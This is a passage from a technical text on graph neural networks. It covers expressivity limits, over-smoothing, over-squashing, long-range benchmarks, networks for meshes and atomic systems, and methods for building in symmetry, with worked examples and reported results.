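The sum counts neighbours, unlike the mean and maximum. It still gives 4 for both 1, 3 and 2, 2, but an earlier layer can make the sums differ by recoding the values. If 1, 2 and 3 become (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the sums are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 0). The mean is better when only proportions matter, since it does not grow with the number of neighbours. The maximum suits tasks that depend on whether any neighbour has a certain feature.

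### What message passing cannot tell apart

A network cannot give different answers for two graphs if its layers always produce the same states for both, however well it is trained. A colouring procedure that Weisfeiler and Leman published in 1968 shows when this happens. It first gives every node the same colour, or a colour based on the node's features. In each round, two nodes get the same new colour if and only if they already share a colour and have the same number of neighbours of each colour. The rounds continue until no colour splits further. If the two graphs then have different numbers of nodes of some colour, they are different graphs. If all the numbers agree, the test is inconclusive.

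For example, a path and a star with four nodes each both have three edges. After one round, the path has two end nodes of one colour and two inner nodes of another. The star has three outer nodes of one colour and a centre of another, so the test separates the two graphs.

*How Powerful Are Graph Neural Networks?* (Xu and colleagues) and *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Neural* (Morris and colleagues, 2019) proved that no message-passing network can separate two graphs that this test fails to separate. The proof goes layer by layer. Suppose that nodes with the same colour after some round also have the same state after the corresponding layer. If two nodes still share a colour after the next round, their previous states match, and so do the collections of their neighbours' states. M, the aggregation and U therefore give both nodes the same new state. Conversely, a network can separate every pair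 of graphs that the test separates if its layers never map two different collections to the same output, which is why GIN uses a sum.

The test cannot distinguish two separate triangles from a single ring of six nodes. Both graphs have six nodes, each with two neighbours. If all features are identical, every node has the same colour and two neighbours of that colour, so no round gives any of them a different colour. Likewise, if every node in a message-passing network starts at 1 and adds up its neighbours' values in each layer, all twelve nodes have the value 2 after one layer and 4 after two. No choice of weights lets the network predict whether the graph is connected or how many triangles it has. Given only carbon atoms and their bonds, a message-passing network also cannot distinguish decalin from bicyclopentyl. Both molecules have ten carbon atoms, but decalin has two six-atom rings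 that share an edge, while bicyclopentyl has two five-atom rings joined by a bond.

Several remedies exist, and each has a cost:

- **Extra features.** Counting the triangles at each node gives 1 everywhere in the two triangles and 0 in the ring. The designer has to know which patterns matter, and counting large ones is slow.
- **Random features.** A different random number at each node tells the nodes apart, but the output then varies from one draw to the next, and equivariance holds only on average.
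- **Marked copies.** The network runs once for each node, with that node marked. The mark can spread to all six nodes of the ring but to only three nodes of the two triangles. A graph of 1,000 nodes needs 1,000 runs.
- **States for groups of nodes.** Morris and colleagues gave a state to each set of k nodes instead of each node. A state for three nodes can record whether they form a triangle. A graph of 1,000 nodes has about 166 million such sets.

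In real graphs, features such as the words of a scientific paper often tell most nodes apart, which makes the limit matter less. The power to separate more graphs also doesn't guarantee better predictions. In *Can You Hear Me Now?*, Miglior, Tolloso and colleagues (2025) trained both GIN and the weaker GCN on several tasks. GIN had an average error of 1.63 when predicting a graph's diameter, the longest of the shortest paths between its nodes, compared with 3.83 for GCN. But GCN was better at predicting the energy of molecules, with an error of 28.1 compared with GIN's 47.9.

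### Whether depth erases differences

A node's state after L layers depends only on nodes up to L edges, or *hops*, away. Adding layers extends this reach, but repeated averaging makes the states more alike. An example is the three-node path with self-loops, where each node takes the mean of its own value and its neighbours' values.

| Layers | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
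| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Many | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The difference between the two ends halves with every layer and is below 0.001 after ten. It is then nearly impossible to tell from the final states which node held the 1, a problem called *over-smoothing*.

Oono and Suzuki proved a version of this for GCNs with trainable weights. In the limit of many layers, a node's state depends only on its number of neighbours and which connected part of the graph it belongs to. Each layer multiplies the distance from this collapsed state by at most sλ, where s is the largest factor by which the weights can stretch a state, and λ is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of Ã, excluding the one for the collapsed state. For the three-node path, λ is 0.5, so the network must collapse if s stays below 2. With larger weights, the bound no longer guarantees a collapse.

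Kormann, Doerr and Lutzeyer (2026), in *Position*, measured how accuracy changes with depth. On Cora, a graph of scientific papers with citations as edges, they compared a GCN with GCNII, a variant that adds each node's initial state back at every layer. The table gives the percentage of papers that each model labelled correctly.

| Layers | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
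| GCN | 77.1 | 74.3 | 36.0 | 31.9 | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| GCNII | 76.3 | 75.3 | 75.7 | 75.6 | 67.3 | 76.3 |

The GCN's identical scores from 16 layers on suggest that it was giving every paper the same label. GCNII avoided the collapse but gained nothing from 62 extra layers. On PubMed, another citation network, its accuracy rose only from 88.3 to 88.6 per cent. On Roman-empire, a graph in which neighbours tend to have different labels, its accuracy peaked at 65.1 per cent with four layers and fell to 58.0 per cent with 64. Kormann and colleagues conclude that the distant nodes in these datasets contain little information about the label, so preventing over-smoothing brings little benefit. They add that designers who want a deeper network can add layers to the update function U, which does not mix neighbours.

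Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica (2025), in *Oversmoothing, "Oversquashing", Heterophily, Long-Range, and more*, dispute that over-smoothing is a general property of graph networks. A common measure of it is the *Dirichlet energy*, the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring states. For the values (0.50, 0.33, 0) on the path, this is 0.17² + 0.33² ≈ 0.14. Doubling all the values quadruples the energy without making the nodes any easier to tell apart. They found that scale had a similar effect on Cora, where a GCN's energy fell sharply with depth under the usual weights but rose sharply when they doubled the weights. When they divided the energy by the overall size of the states, it stayed nearly flat in both cases. The divided measure fell with depth for GraphSAGE and graph attention, and GIN's undivided energy grew even under the usual weights. Whether a network appears to over-smooth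 therefore depends on the architecture, the scale of the weights and the measure.

A collapse is not always harmful. If all the nodes of one class converge to one point and those of another class to a different point, the energy falls but classification becomes easier. A few rounds of averaging can have this effect by removing noise within each class before the classes merge. Accuracy can also fall without a collapse. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica cite an experiment in which GCNs lost accuracy with depth whether or not their layers had constant terms, but the energy collapsed only in the networks without them. Deep networks also suffer from *vanishing gradients*, where the training signal becomes too weak to adjust the early layers. Fitting a simple classifier to the states after each layer is therefore a better way to test whether smoothing causes the loss of accuracy than relying on the energy.

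Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica also question the belief that message passing works when neighbours share a label (homophily) and fails when they do not (heterophily). In one example, every edge joins nodes of different classes and all nodes have identical features, but nodes in the two classes have different numbers of neighbours. One layer that sums over neighbours classifies every node correctly, while a mean would fail because it gives every node the same value. In another example, nearly all neighbours share a label, but the label depends on whether a node is more than five hops from a particular node, so a network with few layers cannot solve the task.

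### Whether distant information gets through

In a binary tree of depth 8, the root is eight hops from 2⁸ = 256 leaves. If the root's label depends on the leaves, the network needs at least eight layers, and everything it retains about the leaves has to fit into the root's state. If each leaf holds a yes or a no, recording them all takes 256 bits, but a state of eight 16-bit numbers has only 128. A longer state may have enough room, but the network still has to learn to pack the information into it, and each further level of the tree doubles the amount. Alon and Yahav (2021) identified this problem, known as *over-squashing*, and *Short-Range Oversquashing* (2025) describes the tree task they used to demonstrate it.

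Topping and colleagues (2022) put the problem in terms of sensitivity. The *Jacobian* ∂h_i/∂x_j measures how much the final state of node i changes when the input at node j changes slightly. *On the Trade-off between Over-smoothing and Over-squashing in Deep Graph Neural Networks* (2022) gives their bound for two nodes that are r + 1 hops apart:

|∂h_i^(r+1)/∂x_j| ≤ (αβ)^(r+1) · (Â^(r+1))_ij.

The constants α and β limit how strongly the update and message functions can amplify a change, and Â is the normalised adjacency matrix. The entry (Â^(r+1))_ij is the sum, over all walks of r + 1 steps between the two nodes, of the product of the edge weights along each walk.

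Only one eight-step walk leads from a leaf of the tree to the root. With the GCN's weights, the edge at the root contributes a factor of 1/√12, the six middle edges 1/4 each, and the edge at the leaf 1/√8. Their product is about 0.000025, so if αβ = 1, changing a leaf's input by 1 changes the root's state by at most about that amount. Doubling αβ raises this limit 256-fold, but it also raises the limits for nearby nodes and can make training unstable.

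Sensitivity also depends on the shape of the graph. If only a few paths link two distant regions, most messages between them have to pass through the same nodes (*Graph Rewiring in GNNs to Mitigate Over-Squashing and Over-Smoothing*, 2024). Topping and colleagues detected these bottlenecks using *curvature*, which is strongly negative for an edge that bridges two clusters. *Effects of Dropout on Performance in Long-range Graph Learning Tasks* (2025) lists other measures, including the time a random walk takes to travel between two nodes and back.

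These measures led to *rewiring*, which changes the edges along which messages travel. Joining the root of the tree to all 16 nodes at level 4 reduces its distance from the leaves from eight hops to five. Some methods instead add a virtual node connected to every other node, which puts all nodes within two hops of each other. Graph transformers let every node exchange information directly with every other. Rewiring preserves equivariance only if the rule for adding edges does not depend on how the nodes are numbered, so a program that breaks ties by choosing the lowest-numbered node loses the guarantee. Each added edge can also change predictions, which an attacker can exploit.

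Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica argue that the word "over-squashing" is used for two different problems. A *topological bottleneck* is a narrow place in the graph. A *computational bottleneck* arises when too many messages, including repeated messages from the same node, feed into one state. A large square grid has no narrow place, but 4⁸ = 65,536 eight-step walks start at an interior node, even though only 144 other nodes lie within eight hops of it. A node with thousands of neighbours has a computational bottleneck after a single layer, so this kind of bottleneck can also occur over short distances.

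This distinction affects the choice of remedy. Adding edges shortens distances but enlarges the computation at every node if the number of layers stays the same. In the rewired tree, the root receives 18 messages per layer instead of two. Removing messages can cut off the only route between two regions. A bottleneck does no harm if the task needs no information from the other side. Kormann and colleagues report that methods to reduce over-squashing brought no significant gains in their tests, and suggest that the useful information in many datasets lies within a few hops.

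Language transformers, which are graph networks on sequences of words, can lose information in a similar way. In *Transformers Need Glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved that when a model predicts the next word from the state at the last position, two different inputs can leave almost the same state there. As a simplified example, suppose that the state is the average of the input, and the input is a row of ones followed by a zero. With 100 ones the average is 0.9901, and with 101 it is 0.9902. A common 16-bit number format has steps of about 0.004 in this range and rounds both to the same value, so no later computation can recover the count. Barbero and colleagues found corresponding counting and copying errors in language models of that time.

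### What long-range tests have found

In *Long Range Graph Benchmark*, Dwivedi and colleagues (2022) assembled five datasets that seemed to require information from distant nodes, and reported that graph transformers did significantly better on them than message-passing networks. Tönshoff and colleagues (2023) then tuned the message-passing networks more carefully, which removed part of the transformers' advantage and raised the question of whether the tasks were long-range at all.

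Bamberger, Gutteridge and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Long-Range Interactions in Graph Neural Networks*, proposed a way to measure this. The *range* of a network at node u is the average distance of the nodes that influence it, weighted by the strength of their influence:

range(u) = Σ_v |∂h_u/∂x_v| · d(u, v) / Σ_v |∂h_u/∂x_v|.

If half of the influence comes from the node itself, 30 per cent from one hop away and 20 per cent from five hops away, the range is (0.5 × 0) + (0.3 × 1) + (0.2 × 5) = 1.3 hops. Bamberger and colleagues trained several networks on three of the 2022 tasks and compared range with accuracy. On a task that labels regions of photographs, message-passing networks had a range of two to three hops and transformers about ten, and the networks with longer ranges did better. On two tasks about peptides (short chains of amino acids), the message-passing networks had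 a range of about one hop and outperformed the transformers. The peptide tasks therefore seem to depend mostly on nearby nodes, though the evidence is a correlation across only a few networks.

Miglior and colleagues built a benchmark, ECHO, from graphs with diameters between 17 and 40. In three tasks that depend on paths across the graph, the network predicts each node's distance from a marked source, each node's *eccentricity* (its distance from the farthest node) and the graph's diameter. Other tasks concern molecules. The table gives average errors for five of the networks. SWAN is a message-passing network whose update keeps signals from dying out, GPS combines message passing with attention between all nodes, and GRIT is a graph transformer.

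| Network | Distance from source | Eccentricity | Diameter | Molecular energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 2.10 | 5.23 | 3.83 | 28.1 |
| GIN | 2.23 | 4.87 | 1.63 | 47.9 |
| SWAN | 0.90 | 4.84 | 1.12 | 12.6 |
| GPS | 0.47 | 4.76 | 2.16 | 5.3 |
| GRIT | 0.12 | 5.09 | 1.01 | 25.5 |

Attention helped greatly with distances from the source, but no network did well on eccentricity. GRIT was best at two of the tasks but did little better than the GCN on energy. SWAN came close to GRIT on the diameter without attention, so message passing can transmit distant information if its update preserves the signal. Neither message passing nor attention dominates on graph tasks in general. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) identified the leading method on each dataset with results from at least five papers. Message passing led on 47.2 per cent of these datasets and graph transformers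 on 39.1 per cent, with little change in two years.

ECHO's training and test graphs cover the same distances, so a good score does not mean that a network has learned a rule that holds at longer distances. *Graph Hierarchical Recurrence for Long-Range Generalization* (2026) tests networks both within and beyond the trained range. A-DGN, another message-passing network with an update that preserves signals, predicted distances from the source with an average error of 0.18 within that range (1 to 21 hops) and 5.18 beyond it (22 to 40 hops). In the same paper, graph transformers ran out of memory on the largest of the grid-shaped test graphs because they compute attention between all pairs of nodes.

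Bianchi (2026), in *Reachability is not enough*, tested whether networks use the full distance their layers allow. In one task, a network had to copy one of five labels from a marked node to another node on the same path, ignoring three decoys. Training used distances of two to ten hops, and nearly all the graph networks learned these almost perfectly. But four networks with a reach of 20 hops had fallen to about 20 per cent accuracy, the rate for guessing, by 15 hops. Stable-ChebNet, which uses polynomial filters, was still at 95 per cent at 20 hops and fell to 20 per cent at 21, where its reach ends. GPS and GRIT stayed at 100 per cent up to 40 hops.

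Bianchi gives one reason why the distance a network can reach differs from the distance it uses. Repeated averaging spreads information like a random walk, which keeps doubling back. After T steps, one per layer, most of the information has travelled only about √T hops, so covering 10 hops takes about 100 layers and covering 20 takes about 400. Polynomial filters that combine positive and negative contributions avoid this, and need a number of steps roughly proportional to the range.

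A network that fails to use distant nodes can still have a low average error, because those nodes often contribute only a small part of the total. A safer test is to change the input at a distant node and check whether the output changes as it should. Bianchi did something similar with ECHO's molecules, using pairs of atoms whose surroundings were identical within two, three or four bonds. The networks had to identify which atom in each pair had the larger electric charge. When he removed everything outside the matching surroundings, they could only guess, and scored 50 per cent. With the complete molecules, GRIT scored 69 per cent, so the distant atoms helped. A message-passing network with three layers stayed at 50 per cent on the pairs that matched to three or four bonds, because three layers could not pass information from the atoms that differed.

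## Building networks for curved surfaces and points in space

A plain message-passing network uses the edges of a graph but not the angles between them, which carry much of the information about a surface or a molecule. De Haan, Weiler and colleagues (2020), in *Gauge Equivariant Mesh CNNs*, placed handwritten digits on a *mesh*, a surface made of triangles. A graph network that treated all neighbours alike misclassified 19.8 per cent of the digits. A network of the same size whose filters depended on direction misclassified 0.6 per cent on a flat mesh. Such filters need a reference direction from which to measure angles, and a curved surface has no natural one.

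### Why a filter cannot simply slide

In an image, "up" is the same at every pixel, so a filter keeps its orientation as it slides. The closest equivalent on a surface is *parallel transport*, which means carrying an arrow along a path without turning it relative to the surface. On a sphere, this goes as follows:

1. Start on the equator with an arrow pointing north, and walk to the North Pole with the arrow pointing straight ahead.
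2. Turn right by 90 degrees without turning the arrow, which now points to the left, and walk down to the equator. The arrow now points east.
3. Turn right again and walk west along the equator to the starting point. The arrow still points east.

The arrow has turned by 90 degrees, although it never turned relative to the surface. The path encloses one eighth of the sphere, and on a sphere of radius 1 the turn in radians equals the enclosed area, here 4π/8 = π/2. If a filter were carried from one point to another, its final orientation would therefore depend on the route.

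Choosing a direction at every point in advance does not solve the problem. Cohen, Weiler and colleagues (2019) note in *Gauge Equivariant Convolutional Networks and the Icosahedral CNN* that any such choice must change abruptly somewhere on a whole sphere. Group convolution still works on the sphere because rotations can carry any point to any other, but the surface of a human body has no such symmetries.

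### Patches, heat and local frames

An early answer was to try every orientation of the filter. In *Geodesic convolutional neural networks on Riemannian manifolds*, Masci, Boscaini and colleagues (2015) placed a small disc around each vertex, with a radius of about one per cent of the largest distance across the shape. Each point in the disc is located by an angle and its *geodesic* distance from the centre, the length of the shortest path along the surface. The program measures the angle from an arbitrary mesh edge, so it applies the filter in every rotation and keeps the largest result. Starting from another edge only reorders the results, so the maximum stays the same. However, the next layer receives this maximum without the direction that produced it. The same loss made Cohen and Welling's network less accurate when it took a maximum after every layer.

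Spectral methods avoid angles by using the Laplace–Beltrami operator, the surface counterpart of the graph Laplacian. As on graphs, a filter defined by one weight per eigenvector does not transfer from one shape to another. *DiffusionNet* (Sharp, Attaiki and colleagues, 2020) instead lets each feature spread over the surface like heat, for a time t learned in training. Heat flow multiplies the component with eigenvalue λ by e^(−λt). On the three-node path from the previous section, the signal (1, 0, 0) becomes (0.91, 0.09, 0.00) after t = 0.1 and (0.53, 0.32, 0.16) after t = 1. As t increases, information spreads from a local neighborhood to the whole shape. The same value of t works on any surface because it sets how long heat flows and is not tied to particular eigenvectors.

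Heat spreads equally in all directions, so DiffusionNet also computes the gradient of each feature, an arrow in the direction of steepest increase, and takes dot products between the arrows at each vertex. Changing the local frame rotates all the arrows together and leaves their dot products unchanged. The network can also learn to rotate one arrow before taking the dot product. For the gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1), rotating the first by a quarter turn gives a dot product of 1. In the mirror image, the second gradient is (0, −1) and the dot product is −1. The network can therefore distinguish the left and right sides of a symmetrical body if the mesh specifies which side of the surface is the outside.

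Cohen and colleagues accept an arbitrary frame at each point, called a *gauge*, and design the layer so that the choice does not affect the result. On a mesh, de Haan and colleagues write the layer as

f_p′ = K_self f_p + Σ_q K(θ_pq) ρ(g_(q→p)) f_q.

Here f_q is the feature at a neighbour q of vertex p, and θ_pq is the direction of q in p's frame. The matrix ρ(g_(q→p)) carries the feature from q to p by parallel transport and re-expresses it in p's frame. For example, if the surface is flat between the two vertices and p's frame is turned 90 degrees anticlockwise from q's, an arrow that is (1, 0) in q's frame becomes (0, −1) in p's. It is the same arrow, but its coordinates are now in p's frame, so it can be added to other arrows at p.

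The choice of p's frame does not affect the result if the kernel K satisfies the constraint for steerable filters. The constraint applies at each vertex separately because every frame can turn independently. Transport over a single short edge avoids the ambiguity of choosing between long routes. In de Haan and colleagues' network, the linear layers are exactly equivariant, but the nonlinear step samples a finite number of angles. With the five samples they used for human bodies, this step is exactly equivariant only when frames turn by multiples of 72 degrees.

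### Bending, remeshing and damaged scans

All three methods can work from intrinsic geometry, meaning distances and angles within the surface, which stay the same when a sheet of paper is bent. De Haan and colleagues' network had exactly the same error on bent sheets as on flat ones. DiffusionNet is also invariant to bending if its input features are intrinsic, such as how much heat remains at a point after a given time. If the inputs are raw coordinates, it is not invariant even to rotations, so users have to add rotated copies to the training data.

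Skin stretches as well as bends, so real bodies fit this idealisation only roughly. When de Haan and colleagues added random bumps to their sheets, which changes distances within the surface, most networks made more errors as roughness increased. Training on rougher sheets made a network more tolerant of bumps, but the one trained on the roughest sheets did no better than chance on smooth ones. The graph network that did not use angles had the same 19.8 per cent error on every sheet, because bumps do not change which vertices are joined.

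Remeshing replaces a surface's triangles but leaves its shape almost unchanged. A common test uses FAUST, a set of 100 scans of human bodies. The network must match every vertex to the same place on a reference body, and de Haan and colleagues' network matched 99.73 per cent correctly. However, all the FAUST meshes join their vertices in the same pattern, so a network can partly identify a vertex from the pattern instead of the shape. Sharp and colleagues trained several networks on the original meshes and tested them on remeshed versions of the test bodies. The table gives the average distance from the correct point, as a percentage of the largest distance across the body.

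| Network | Original mesh | Even triangles | Denser in places | Simplified | Points only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSCNN (polynomial filters) | 0.05 | 35.29 | 19.09 | 41.15 | – |
| HSN (features rotate with local frames) | 9.57 | 20.01 | 24.84 | 25.40 | – |
| PointNet (ignores edges) | 3.83 | 2.92 | 3.04 | 2.67 | 2.60 |
| DiffusionNet | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 2.59 |

The network with the lowest error on the original meshes was among the worst on the new ones. A polynomial filter reaches across a fixed number of edges, so refining the mesh shortens its reach over the surface, whereas how far heat spreads depends on t. HSN's results show that a network can be independent of the local frame and still depend on the mesh. Sharp and colleagues did not test de Haan and colleagues' network in this way, so its result of 99.73 per cent is little evidence of how it would handle new triangles.

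Errors in a scan can be worse than a change in how the surface is divided into triangles. If a hand rests on a hip, the scanner may fuse the two, and the distance between them along the surface drops from the length of an arm and half a torso to zero. Methods based on geodesic patches, heat flow or transport then treat the hand and hip as neighbours. *SGMatch* (2026) compares methods on TOPKIDS, a set of shapes with this kind of damage. AttnFMaps, which is purely intrinsic, had an average error of 23.4. The error was 5.0 for HybridFMap, which also uses the surface's position in space, and 2.9 for SGMatch, which adds features that help identify body parts. *From Feature Learning to Spectral Basis Learning* (2026) describes a purely intrinsic method that performed almost as well as HybridFMap, so position in space helps but may not be essential.

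Gaps in a surface cause the opposite problem, because heat cannot cross between disconnected pieces. Sharp and colleagues found that DiffusionNet gave nonsensical labels when a scan had split a body into separate parts. There is weaker evidence on how methods handle randomly displaced vertices. *RINO* (2026) shows examples in which competing methods mismatch points while its own matches remain reliable, but these are pictures of individual shapes, not averages over a test set.

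The newer *PoissonNet* (Maesumi, Makadia and colleagues, 2025) replaces heat flow with Poisson's equation, whose solution is the signal with gradients that best match a given set. Each layer computes the gradients of the features, rotates and scales them within each triangle using trained weights, and then solves for the new signal. On the three-node path, the values (1, 4, 2) have the differences 3 and −2. Rebuilding a signal with mean zero from these gives (−1.33, 1.67, −0.33). Halving the first difference gives (−0.33, 1.17, −0.83), so one local change affects all three nodes. Heat flow also reaches distant nodes eventually, but by then it has averaged away most of the detail.

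On a task that labels 27 body parts, PoissonNet scored 97.0 per cent, DiffusionNet 96.1 and DeltaConv, which relies on local operations, 88.2. The difference in speed was larger. Including preparation, PoissonNet took about 0.33 seconds on a mesh with 65,000 vertices, while DiffusionNet, which has to compute eigenvectors first, took about 5.4. Maesumi and colleagues also found that PoissonNet produced less distortion around holes. These are their own comparisons, and a method that labels surfaces well may not be the best at matching them. The survey *Non-Rigid 3D Shape Correspondences* (2026) concludes that no single matching approach works in every situation, and lists matching between animal species and matching incomplete scans among the hard cases.

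### What networks for atoms can distinguish

An *interatomic potential* takes the type and position of each atom and predicts the total energy and the force on each atom. Rotating the atoms should leave the energy unchanged and rotate the forces in the same way. To limit computation, most networks pass messages only between atoms within a *cut-off* distance of each other.

Suppose an atom has four neighbours at a distance of 1, arranged either as a flat square or as a tetrahedron, and the cut-off is 1.2. In both arrangements, the neighbours are too far apart to exchange messages with each other. The table shows what the central atom could compute from them.

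| Quantity | Square | Tetrahedron |
|---|---|---|
| Distances to the neighbours | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Sum of the arrows to the neighbours | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Angles between pairs of neighbours | 90° and 180° | 109.5° |
| Sums of x², y² and z² over the arrows | 2, 2, 0 | 1.33, 1.33, 1.33 |

**Distances and angles.** Networks in the first family use only quantities that rotation does not change. Distances alone cannot distinguish the two arrangements, but angles can. Arrangements with equal distances and angles can still differ by a twist about a bond, and detecting the twist requires *dihedral* angles, which involve four atoms. GemNet-OC uses all three quantities, so Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) describe its messages as four-body in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*. Including angles adds computation because atoms can be combined in many ways. An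 atom with 30 neighbours has 30 distances and 435 angles, and if the atom at the other end of a bond also has 30 neighbours, that bond alone has up to 29 × 29 = 841 dihedral angles.

**Vectors.** The second family carries arrows as well as numbers. The best-known example is the E(n)-equivariant graph neural network, or EGNN, of Satorras and colleagues (2021). It computes a message m_ij from the states of two atoms and the distance between them, then moves each atom:

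x_i′ = x_i + C · Σ_j (x_i − x_j) · φ(m_ij).

Here φ is a small network that returns a single number, and C is a constant. To see that the new positions rotate with the old ones, replace every x by Rx + t, where R is a rotation and t a shift. The shift cancels in x_i − x_j, which becomes R(x_i − x_j). Distances are unchanged, so m_ij and φ(m_ij) are too. R then comes out of the sum:

Rx_i + t + C · Σ_j R(x_i − x_j) · φ(m_ij) = Rx_i′ + t.

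For example, suppose an atom at (0, 0) has neighbours at (1, 0) and (0, 2), with φ equal to 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second, and C = 0.5. The atom moves to 0.5 · [(−1, 0) + (0, −1)] = (−0.5, −0.5). After a quarter turn anticlockwise, the neighbours are at (0, 1) and (−2, 0), and the atom moves to (0.5, −0.5), which is the first result after the same turn. The proof also holds for reflections.

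EGNN needs little computation because it handles only pairs of atoms, but it cannot distinguish the square from the tetrahedron. The arrows at the centre cancel in both shapes, and each outer atom receives the same message from the same distance, so every layer gives the same result for both. A longer cut-off would distinguish them by letting the outer atoms exchange messages, but the network would have to process more pairs.

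**Spherical tensors.** The feature in the last row of the table separates the arrangements without listing any angles. It belongs to a series of features of increasing *degree* ℓ, each with 2ℓ + 1 components that mix with one another under rotation. Degree 0 is a plain number, degree 1 is an arrow, and degree 2 has five components that describe, for example, whether the neighbours lie in a plane. Higher degrees capture finer detail. For example, turning the tetrahedron upside down leaves the neighbours' summed features unchanged at degrees 0 to 2 but reverses the sign of a component at degree 3.

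These networks combine features by a *tensor product*. For a message from atom j to atom i, Gerhartz, Lippmann and Hamprecht (2025), in *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization*, give the formula

m^(ℓ₃) = Σ C · f_j^(ℓ₁) · R(r) · Y^(ℓ₂)(r̂),

where the sum runs over the components of both features. Y^(ℓ₂) turns the direction r̂ between the atoms into a feature of degree ℓ₂, R(r) is a trained function of their distance, and C stands for the fixed Clebsch–Gordan coefficients, which make the result rotate as a feature of degree ℓ₃. The product of two arrows has 3 × 3 = 9 components, which split into one of degree 0 (the dot product), three of degree 1 (the cross product) and five of degree 2. For (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the dot product is 0 and the cross product is (0, 0, 1).

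Thomas and colleagues introduced this design in Tensor Field Networks (2018), and NequIP (Batzner and colleagues, 2022) applied it to interatomic potentials. MACE (Batatia and colleagues, 2022) first sums the features of all neighbours and then multiplies the sum by itself. This produces combinations of several neighbours without a loop over them, just as (a + b)² contains the product ab, so MACE needs only two rounds of messages.

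Storing one feature of each degree up to a highest degree L takes (L + 1)² numbers, which is 9 for L = 2 and 25 for L = 4, and the computation for a full tensor product grows roughly as L⁶. Passaro and Zitnick (2023) reduced this to L³ by rotating the coordinates so that one axis points along the edge. Most components of Y are then zero, and ordinary linear layers can do the remaining computation. The equivariant Smooth Energy Network (eSEN) of Fu and colleagues (2025) uses this method.

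Gerhartz and colleagues avoid tensor products. Their network, LoCaFormer, predicts a frame at each atom from its surroundings, re-expresses incoming features in that frame, and then applies ordinary layers. Gauge-equivariant networks re-express features similarly on a mesh. They compared LoCaFormer with MACE and with Equiformer, a transformer that uses spherical tensors, on small molecules from the QM9 dataset. The table gives the average errors and the speed.

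| Network | Polarizability (atomic units) | Highest occupied energy level (meV) | Dipole moment (debye) | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equiformer | 0.050 | 14 | 0.010 | 0.8 |
| MACE | 0.038 | 22 | 0.015 | – |
| LoCaFormer, numbers only | 0.057 | 20.8 | 0.030 | 4.5 |
| LoCaFormer, with tensors | 0.052 | 20.6 | 0.018 | 3.8 |

No design was best on every task. Sending tensors instead of plain numbers helped most with the dipole moment, which depends on direction, and made little difference to the energy level. For large interatomic potentials, the 2025 evidence favours spherical tensors. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained four designs on up to 34 million molecular structures, and the error of eSEN, which uses spherical tensors, fell fastest as training compute grew.

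### Smooth cut-offs and two ways to predict forces

A potential with a low average error can still be unsafe to use in a simulation, which moves the atoms in many small steps and feeds each result into the next. Suppose the cut-off is 5 ångströms and an atom drifts from 4.99 to 5.01 ångströms away from its neighbour. Its message disappears, so the predicted energy jumps even though the atom has barely moved. The usual remedy multiplies each message by a factor that falls smoothly to zero at the cut-off, such as ½(1 + cos(πr/5)), where r is the distance between the two atoms. At 4.99 ångströms this factor is already about 0.00001, and its slope also reaches zero at the cut-off. Polynomial factors can make further derivatives vanish as well. Limiting the number of neighbours, for example to the nearest 20, brings the jumps back, because two atoms can swap places in the list. These jumps do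 not break rotational symmetry, so a test of equivariance will not detect them.

A network can predict forces *conservatively*, by outputting only an energy e and taking the force on atom i to be the derivative f_i = −∂e/∂x_i. If two atoms at distance r have the energy (r − 1)², then at r = 1.5 the derivative gives a force of 1 pulling them together. If the energy is invariant under rotation, the forces rotate with the atoms, so even a network that uses only distances and angles can predict them. The forces also do no net work along any path that returns every atom to its starting point, because the energy returns to its starting value.

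In *direct* prediction, the network outputs the forces themselves. This takes less computation because it avoids differentiating through the network, but the forces may not match any energy function. For example, the force (−y, x) on a particle in the plane is equivariant under rotation. If the particle moves counterclockwise around a circle of radius 1, the force has strength 1 and always points along the motion, so each lap adds 2π ≈ 6.28 units of energy without any source. In a long simulation, such errors can accumulate until the atoms heat up or cool down for no physical reason.

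Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained their networks to predict forces directly, and describe a second stage in which the designer removes the force output and fine-tunes the network to derive forces from the energy. Most of the training then uses direct prediction, which takes less computation, and the finished model's forces are conservative. The model still needs smooth cut-offs, because the energy has no finite derivative where it jumps.

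## Deciding whether to build symmetry in or let the model learn it

Steerable filters, local frames and tensor products all take extra computation and programming, and they usually make a network slower. Several other methods can make an ordinary network's outputs respect a symmetry without changing its layers. The designer therefore has to judge whether equivariant layers are worth the extra time and effort.

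### Five ways to make a model symmetric

Suppose the correct output for an image is 9 however the image is rotated, but an ordinary network predicts 8, 11, 9 and 12 for its four quarter-turn rotations. The table shows how each method handles this inconsistency.

| Method | Outputs for the four turns | Exact symmetry? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivariant layers | One shared value | Yes | Special layers, in training and in use |
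| Data augmentation | All closer to 9 | No | Longer training |
| Symmetry penalty | Closer together | No | Several runs per training example |
| Test-time averaging | 10, 10, 10, 10 | Yes, for a finite group | One run per group member, in use |
| Canonicalisation | 8, 8, 8, 8 | Yes | Finding the standard pose |

Data augmentation gives the network randomly turned copies of the training images, with labels to match. A symmetry penalty adds a term to the loss:

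L = L_task + λ · L_sym,

where λ sets the weight of the new term. L_sym can be the variance of the predictions over the orbit, which is 2.5 here. It can also be the average error on transformed copies, which makes the penalty a form of augmentation. Neither method guarantees anything about a new image.

Test-time averaging runs the trained network on every transformed version of the input, undoes the transformation on each output and takes the mean:

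f̄(x) = (1/|G|) Σ_g g⁻¹ · f(g·x).

When rotations are continuous, a program can only sample some of them, so the symmetry becomes approximate. Canonicalisation turns the input to a standard pose, runs the network once and turns the output back.

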